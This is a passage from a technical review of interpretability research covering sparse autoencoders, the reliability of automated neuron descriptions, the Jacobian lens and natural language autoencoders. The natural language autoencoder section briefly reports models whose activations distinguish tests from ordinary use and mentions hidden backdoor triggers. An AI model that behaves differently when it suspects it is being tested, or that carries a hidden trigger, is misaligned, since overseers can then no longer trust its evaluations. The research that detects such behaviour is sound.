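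Researchers can sometimes recover a scale by grouping latents afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that fired together more often, or less often, than their individual frequencies would explain. This recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels, as well as a scale nobody had looked for, which seemed to track uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked less well, because latents on the same curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues regard their method as a workaround, since latents that respond to several things blur the groups. If they are right about the geometry, researchers should compare human concepts with groups of latents, because a single latent may cover only a fragment of a concept.

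### Splitting, absorption and composition

The number of latents affects ordinary categories too. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A latent for cats, for example, might split into latents for Siamese, Persian and other breeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into one latent for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

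In absorption, a narrow latent fires in place of a broad one on some of the inputs the broad one would be expected to cover. For example, an SAE might have a latent that fires on words beginning with e but not on "elephant", which has its own latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the same pattern for the letter L and the word "lion".

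The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the network's activation for "elephant" is the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1, one for "begins with e" and one for the animal. With a separate latent for each direction, both latents have an activation of 1, and the penalty is 2λ. If the SAE instead tilts the elephant latent to point halfway between the two directions, that latent can reconstruct the activation exactly on its own, with an activation of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good, so training favours the tilted latent. The network's activation still contains the "begins with e" direction, so the exception in the broad latent comes from the SAE.

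The same incentive can fuse concepts that vary independently. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can reconstruct any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser and reconstructs the activations equally well, but the network has no separate variable for blue squares.

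### A network that stores attributes

People can recognise "blue square" as a combination, but the error is much harder to notice when a combination has its own word.

Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw the picture from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the later layers, using requests for many kinds of animal, might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger SAE might add "fat giraffe". The "giraffe" latent could have a very high F1 because requests for giraffes all produce similar numbers.

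But the later layers do not use the category of giraffes. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. A list of animal latents would give no reason to expect this. "Giraffe" would be an imposed category, because the requests cluster by species and the SAE's preference for sparsity turns the clusters into latents. Activating the "giraffe" latent might not reveal the mistake, because it would move all fifty numbers towards those of a giraffe and the network would draw one. Changing tail length alone would be a better test.

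This example may not fully carry over to language models. The drawing network has only one task, while a language model has many, few of which matter for any given input. An SAE has to share its latents among all of them, so it may not have a thousand to spare for animals. Fifty attribute latents that fire together could then be the better use of limited space. This suggests that the problem is real but depends on the size of the SAE, and that larger SAEs are more prone to it.

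### Same network, different random seeds

Researchers choose an SAE's size deliberately, but its latents also depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired up the latents one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible, and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 means that they are at right angles, and 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees.)

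Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Agreement rose with longer training and fell when SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once.

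At least some of the latents without counterparts were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that an SAE could find this category.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured this latent by latent, using 96 Top-K SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, and the study compared only decoder directions. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data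 (10 billion word-pieces), about 8% still reappeared in at most 5% of runs.

The type of SAE made a large difference, as this comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues shows:

| SAE type | Latents active at once | Stable (at least 95% of runs) | Unstable (at most 5% of runs) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| Top-K | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

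The most repeatable SAE also left out the most, so repeatability alone is a poor way to choose between methods.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that the number of latents active at once, k, mattered even more. They trained Top-K SAEs with three seeds on a smaller Pythia model. About 64% of latents recurred across all three seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256 most latents rarely or never fired, but even among those that did fire, only about 16% recurred.

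Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours recurred across runs more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find a direction with no close alternatives. The matched latents also fired on the same word-pieces, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches did not. This suggests that the matches were not just a result of crowding, which gives almost any latent a similar one nearby. Crowded regions may contain concepts important enough for every run to assign many latents to them.

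The instability matters less than the raw percentages suggest, because the latents a researcher would most want to interpret are also more likely to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen stable latents, and then four times as many unstable ones to allow for how rarely those fire. Switching off the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of the unstable latents were also more often about spelling, with 39% mentioning substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents.

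Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise. Each run may be choosing different axes for the same region, as two people might draw coordinate axes at different angles on the same sheet of paper. Describing one of these latents would then mean describing an arbitrary choice of axis. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with planted features, though they do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

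Agreement between seeds is useful evidence that a latent isn't an accident of initialisation. It may be somewhat inflated in all three studies because the compared runs saw the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes latents easier to match. A more basic limitation is that the runs also share an architecture and a bias towards sparsity, which might lead every run to find the "giraffe" latent in the drawing network.

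### What a unique answer requires

Mathematicians studied a version of this problem before SAEs became popular. Dictionary learning takes many lists of numbers and looks for a set of directions such that each list is a weighted sum of a few directions. The solution is identifiable if the data permit only one set of directions, ignoring their order and scale.

A classical condition for a unique decomposition uses the spark of a set of directions, which is the size of the smallest linearly dependent group among them. A group is linearly dependent if one member is a weighted sum of the others. If at most s latents are active at once and the spark is greater than 2s, then each activation has only one decomposition into s or fewer latents. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2s directions that equals zero. Those directions would be linearly dependent,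 which the condition rules out.

This condition makes the active latents unique once the directions are known. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the directions are also unique, up to order and scale, if the spark is greater than 2s and every combination of s concepts can occur. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce the spark condition, so ordinary SAEs lack this guarantee. The condition is also hard to check after training. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so people rely on substitutes.

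This requirement can be hard to meet. Lim and colleagues' activations had 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions could be independent. With k = 256, every possible group of 512 latents would have to be independent, which is the largest number the space allows. This may partly explain why so few latents recurred at that setting, although Lim and colleagues did not test it.

Real SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so it isn't enough for directions to be barely independent. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs will nearly agree under four conditions:

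- their reconstruction error is low
- the data cover the space of activations densely enough
- concepts that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions
- concepts occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together

Other results depend on similar assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that each input contains few features and that the features are almost at right angles to each other. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the extreme case where an input almost never contains more than one feature. Some SAEs are far from this case because they use 64 latents for a single word-piece.

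Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with exactly the same latents can still activate different ones for the same input. In pairs of Top-K SAEs for Pythia 160M, they found that matched latents had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of latents that the two SAEs activated for the same input had an intersection over union of only 0.40. Two researchers using these SAEs could therefore have similar lists of concepts but disagree about which ones were present in a given sentence.

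Nelson and colleagues raised this overlap to 0.63 by letting latents take negative values, though this made reconstruction slightly worse. Another version with a more powerful encoder reached 0.997 on artificial data but only 0.38 on Pythia, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Paulo and Belrose likewise blame the SAE loss's many local optima, solutions that no small change improves.

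Bhalla and colleagues offer a different explanation for why runs disagree. If a concept lies on a curve, there are many equally good ways to divide it into pieces, and different runs may find different ones. Better training would not remove this disagreement. The identifiability results assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. If that is false for a network, even a perfectly repeatable SAE would give a misleading picture of it.

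### Whether there is one right grain

Some researchers hoped that large enough SAEs would find a network's basic units. Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic, meaning they do not break down into smaller units. They tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now counted twice.

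Larger SAEs for GPT-2 had some latents that divided the smaller SAEs' material more finely and others that captured material the smaller SAEs had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The same pattern appeared at each step up to 12,288 latents.

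Leask and colleagues tested whether latents were atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, which had 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's pieces picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

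This is decent evidence that many latents are composites, but the pieces may not be basic units either. They accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and they come from another SAE that was also trained to favor sparsity. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

SAEs of different sizes may not need to agree. The same animal can be a Siamese, a cat and a mammal, and a network could use all three categories. On this view, each size gives a valid decomposition at a different level of detail, and a researcher should pick the size that suits the task, as Leask and colleagues recommend. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

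This is a good answer to feature splitting, but it doesn't fit every disagreement. Two SAEs of the same size with different seeds do not obviously differ in grain, though they may have divided the same curve or region differently. Nelson and colleagues also object that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, they "cannot both be correct". This objection doesn't apply to claims about what information the activations carry, since they can carry information about both cats and Siamese cats. But it does apply to the drawing network, where fifty attributes and a thousand animals are not two grains of the same mechanism, because only the attributes explain how the network could draw a unicorn.

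If several grains are valid, we also cannot treat an SAE as an inventory of a network's concepts. The researcher then chooses the grain, and that choice partly determines how well the latents match human concepts. An SAE whose latents are about as broad as everyday words will have more latents that people can name, even if the network uses broader or narrower distinctions. The share of latents that match human concepts therefore depends on both the network and the particular SAE. Neurons, by contrast, are part of the network and do not depend on an SAE's size or seed.

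## How parts get their descriptions, and what the describer adds

Neurons and latents come without names, and a network can have millions of them, too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore usually have a language model write the descriptions. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied the method to SAE latents (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

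### The automated pipeline

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run a large collection of texts through the network, record how active the part is at each word-piece, and keep the passages that activate it most strongly.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, the describer, and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the scorer, and have it predict the part's activity on passages that the describer did not see.
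4. Compare the predictions with the real activity. The result is the description score.

Researchers use several kinds of prediction. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four scores:

- For simulation, the scorer predicts the activation at every word-piece, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- For detection, the scorer sorts whole passages into those that activate the part and those that do not. The score is the chance that it ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.
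- For fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some word-pieces marked and judges whether the marks fit the description.
- For purity, the scorer rates how well ordinary passages fit the description, and the score is high if the best-fitting passages are also the ones with the strongest activations.

All four concern the inputs that activate a part, so a description can do well on any of them and still be wrong about how the part affects the network's output.

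Human categories can enter at every step. The describer learned from human writing and uses phrases people already use, so a pattern without a familiar phrase is likely to get the nearest available one. The scorer learned from similar text, so it would probably misread a description that used a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense and give it a lower score, even if that sense fitted the part better. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash both to write most of the descriptions and to score all of them.

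### A Colorado neuron described as "US states"

The comparison passages in step 3 can hide a large error. Suppose a neuron fires only on passages about Colorado, and the describer labels it "US states". Every passage the describer was given mentions a US state, so the description fits all of them.

A detection test of the description could use 100 passages that activate the neuron and 100 random ones, two of which happen to mention another state. A second test could replace the random passages with 100 about other states.

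| Description | Correct, random comparison | Correct, other states as comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "US states" | 198 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| "Colorado" | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The detection score for "US states" falls from 0.99 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The first test was easy because half of its passages were about Colorado and almost none were about other states. In ordinary text, if all fifty states came up equally often, the neuron would fire on only 2% of passages about US states. Its precision for "US states" would be 1, its recall 0.02 and its F1 about 0.04. Detection tests nonetheless usually use random comparison passages.

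Simulation might catch the mistake if enough of the passages name several states. In "she drove from Colorado to Utah", a scorer relying on "US states" would predict activity on "Utah", where the neuron is inactive. Including near misses, such as passages about Utah and Wyoming, is more reliable. But someone has to guess which near misses matter, and people tend to choose them by topic. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a real Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to "tornado", a word that looks like "Colorado" but that few people would think to include in a test about states.

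Real descriptions contain errors of this kind. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents and neurons, gives two automatic descriptions for one latent. One is about places and people associated with Colorado, and the other is about law enforcement and government bodies, particularly in Colorado. The latent most strongly promotes words such as "Denver", "Boulder" and "Broncos", which fit the first description much better. Descriptions can also be too narrow. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that a latent labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts also fired on "moral" and other words containing "or".

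Describing a part's output separately from its inputs can reveal a mismatch between them. The system presented in *ADAG* (2026) described one part's inputs as questions asking for state capitals, but its output as state names beginning with "New", such as New Hampshire and New Mexico. Someone who read only the first description could easily have mistaken the part for a general detector of states.

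### The choice of texts and the BERT illusion

In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron seemed to share a clear theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. A researcher who looked at only one of the datasets could have described the neuron with confidence.

This can happen because any dataset contains only some of the inputs that a neuron could respond to. In a collection of police reports, the top passages for a neuron that responds to Colorado might all be about Colorado sheriffs, and in a collection of sports news they might all be about Denver's teams. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the BERT result among the observations that led researchers away from neurons. But researchers use the same pipeline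 to describe SAE latents, so moving to latents did not remove the problem.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for latents. In each experiment they scored about 250 latents repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline. Their reliability figure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score and around 0 if the differences between latents do not persist. These are the results for SAEs trained on Pythia 160M:

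| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Describer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Latents' scores were unstable even between two general collections of web text, and between two random draws from the same collection. Specialisation may explain why a latent scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, but it would not explain this instability. When latents were ranked by simulation, detection or purity, the ten best on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

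Averages were much steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. A claim about the average latent is therefore safer than a claim that a particular latent is unusually interpretable. Comparisons between types of SAE are also unreliable, because the type never explained more than 11% of the variation.

Changing the describer mattered less than changing the examples, except for fuzzing. But both describers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, learned from human writing and could share blind spots, so this result does not show that their vocabulary is neutral. The figures measure consistency, and a score can be consistently misleading, as when "US states" is tested against random text. Even parts of untrained networks with random weights can get good description scores.

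Someone must also choose how strongly a part has to activate to count as active. A describer that sees only the strongest examples may miss what the part does at lower strengths, but one that sees weaker examples may find no common theme. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they have little effect. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model and its loss rose by only 2.9%. A small average rise could still hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

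Researchers have responded to the BERT illusion in several ways. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's description into simple components, groups them into separate meanings, and revises each one using the neuron's measured activations. This helps with neurons that respond to several things, though it still depends on which passages the search finds. Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when it fires does not mention John. The neuron's output is easy to describe, even though its inputs alone might seem unrelated.

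Zhang and colleagues point out that searching for a concept and describing a part can give different answers. In their example, a neuron fires on all tigers and also on cars. A search for tigers would count it as a match, but a description of the neuron would have to mention both tigers and cars.

### The Jacobian lens

Some newer methods translate activations into words without collecting a part's top examples. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, finds the words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

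A language model ends by multiplying its final residual stream by a fixed matrix W, which gives a score for every word-piece in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this final step directly to a middle layer. But the same direction can mean different things in different layers, so the logit lens often gives nonsense for early ones. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a change at the middle layer would affect the final one:

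J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at position t)

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in the earlier stream changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. For an activation h, the lens then computes

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm is the network's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. On a single prompt, the effect of an activation depends on how that prompt happens to use it. Averaging over many prompts is meant to isolate the words that the activation tends to promote in general.

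When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Both words plausibly describe the model's progress through the task, and no describer had to guess them from examples.

The lens chooses words based on the network's own effects, but only from a vocabulary fixed in advance. It ranks that whole vocabulary for any activation, so there is always a top word, even in roughly the first third of the network, where most readouts are uninterpretable. A direction can also promote a word without representing its meaning. For example, a direction that makes "Denver" more likely could represent Colorado, the Broncos or high altitude.

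The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single word-piece. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to phrases by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. It checks the method by swapping in a different activation and seeing whether the ranking of the phrases changes accordingly.

### Natural language autoencoders

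A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the latents of an SAE with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation in place of a word-piece and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the original activation.

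Training rewards the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately, and trains the reconstructor to do so. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstruction is always the average activation, and 1 if it is always perfect. The NLAs for Claude reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

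The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text. In some early runs, the verbaliser's output became garbled while the FVE went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

A describer's categories also enter through the summaries, which Claude wrote from the text without seeing any activations. Its instructions were to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point, and they suggested kinds of features to consider, such as grammatical constraints, genre and the direction of an argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this method introduces unknown biases. After this first stage, the NLAs typically already had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, so a good part of the final score may come from identifying what the text is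 about.

### What a good reconstruction proves

According to Šekrst and Geld, a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text describes it correctly. An NLA's text could in principle work like a library's shelf mark, which identifies a book without describing its contents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the text contained a hidden code. They paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

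But false statements can also help the reconstruction. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA generated a false but relevant claim, that the text mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing a true one damaged the reconstruction most on average, followed by a false but relevant one, then an unrelated one. The pattern was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the NLA's descriptions for their themes, especially those that recur at several positions, and confirming important findings by other methods.

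Claims in NLA text about the input are easy to check, but the text also contains claims about the model itself, such as that it suspects a test. These claims of suspicion appeared more often in transcripts of tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation tracking artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. The experiments suggest that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they don't establish that it should be called "suspicion".

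### When something has no wording

An NLA can pass on information only through text, so a distinction it cannot put into words is either lost or given an approximate name. An SAE handles this case better in one respect, because a latent that nobody can describe still has a number, and researchers can record when it fires and switch it off. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation, a stable way to refer to a representation, from interpretation, an explanation of what distinction it encodes. An SAE can provide designation without interpretation. With an NLA, a missing distinction may leave no trace except a lower FVE, which does not identify what was lost.

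This problem is mild when a language merely has no single word for a concept. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English does not. An English-speaking describer might label a latent for lighter blue "blue", but could easily write "light blue". Other distinctions might take a page of text to describe, and the NLAs for Claude are limited to fewer than 500 word-pieces.

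A model may also hold information that it cannot report even though words for it exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other methods might detect even if the model could not name it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on information that a model has probably not learned to put into words: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. These tests can show whether an NLA reveals things that a model does not normally say, but not how it handles an alien concept, because each correct answer is a familiar human category.

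### Several descriptions for the same facts

Even if researchers knew every input that activates a part and every effect it has, they might still disagree about how to describe it. Barez and colleagues call this the ontology question. Labelling a part a "borzoi detector" means choosing words and a level of detail, and different explanations can fit the same causal evidence. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should look for one correct description or accept several.

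New data can settle some of these disagreements. "Colorado" and "places where Denver is likely to come up" fit many of the same passages, but only "Colorado" fits a passage about the Colorado River in Arizona. Such disagreements can last for years, as they did in research on small networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of addition. As Barez and colleagues recount, a 2023 study explained the networks' method using representation theory, and a 2024 study called that explanation incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized pieces into which a group can be divided. In 2025 a third study found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that covered them.

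Two different descriptions may fit a part's activity equally well in every case. "Colorado" and "the state whose capital is Denver" refer to the same place, so a part's responses could fit both descriptions on every relevant passage. Even a perfect description score would not show whether the network identifies the state by its name, its capital or something else. To find out, researchers would have to trace how the network computes the part's activity.

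## Tests where the true parts are known, or known to be absent

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's latents against one. They can instead build artificial activations from features they chose, train an SAE on them, and check whether its latents match those features. They can also remove something that good latents should depend on, such as the network's training, and check whether the SAE's scores fall.

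In a planted test, the experimenter usually makes each activation by adding up a few fixed directions, which is the structure an SAE assumes. Failure is therefore more informative than success. An SAE that cannot find the directions in this ideal data is unlikely to find such directions in a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail where activations have a different structure. A removal test mainly checks the score used to judge SAEs. If SAEs score just as well on an untrained network, a high score is not evidence that an SAE found something the network learned, though it may have done so.

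*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. The equivalent test for a neural network is to randomise its weights, which removes what it learned, and run the usual analysis. The paper calls passing this test "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations of a trained network could all pass.

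### Recovering planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran tests of both kinds. For the planted test they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation as follows:

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here f is a feature's direction, b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and c is its strength. About 20 features are present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the true values. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

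In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 1 activation in 16 to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail researchers see in practice.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

(BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary from one input to the next. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct activations from nested subsets of its latents.)

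When frequencies varied, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, even though Top-K recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right directions. When frequencies were equal, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Top-K recovered nearly all of them from the same data, so the data cannot explain BatchTopK's failure.

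For some purposes, the figures for varied frequencies are better than they sound. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, but under this distribution the most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Top-K therefore missed most of the features but little of what was present in a typical activation. That doesn't much help someone looking for a rare and dangerous concept.

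Real features also occur together and form hierarchies, which these planted ones did not. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged about two thirds of them in trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" could be present only if "dog" was, and two features directly below the same one could not both be present. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models are also thought to have fewer latents than the model has features. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so a linear method could read the information from the activations.

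Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis is true, but cannot show that the hypothesis is true of a language model, where concepts that lie on curves may cause further failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated, or what else the artificial data leave out. A recovery rate of 9% or 43% on the artificial data is therefore not an estimate of the share of features that an SAE finds in GPT-4.

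The rankings can also change from one study to another. Matryoshka SAEs did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but came last of four types when Korznikov and colleagues tested their own versions on the same benchmark, with a somewhat different measure of recovery.

Planted features can also test the scores researchers use to evaluate SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built an SAE with exactly the right directions and activations. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a standard test of removing spurious correlations. Sparse probing, which predicts a label from a few latents, was a better test because its scores rose with the quality of recovery. But the scores levelled off early. With 16 latents, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while average similarity to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

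Chanin could not check description scores this way, because a planted feature is a random direction with no meaning to describe. Planted tests of this kind can show whether an SAE recovers a network's parts, but not whether people would have a concept for a perfectly recovered part.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues made SAEs that could learn only some of what an SAE normally learns. They trained them on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents each, in three versions:

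- In the frozen-decoder version, each latent's direction d is random and never changes. Training can still adjust the encoder, and so when each latent fires.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that determine when latents fire are random. Training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or more, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

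In the main results, these baselines score about as well as fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The description score is accuracy on a detection test. Sparse probing here uses the single best latent for a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Guessing would score 0.5 on either of these two tests. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

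These pairs do not all come from the same baseline. The results for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer show how the baselines differ:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE throughout. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on variance explained. Some of the remaining ties are not very informative, because at two of the three layers even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, and an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact, which is 0 for such an edit, and success at leaving other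 facts alone, which is 1.

The soft-frozen SAE did best on editing, but it may have learned a good deal during training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within the permitted angle of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match with an arbitrary feature, but not a partial one. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a direction at right angles to r. If training turns u towards a real feature, the latent can have a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68, so a good score does not seem to require a close match.

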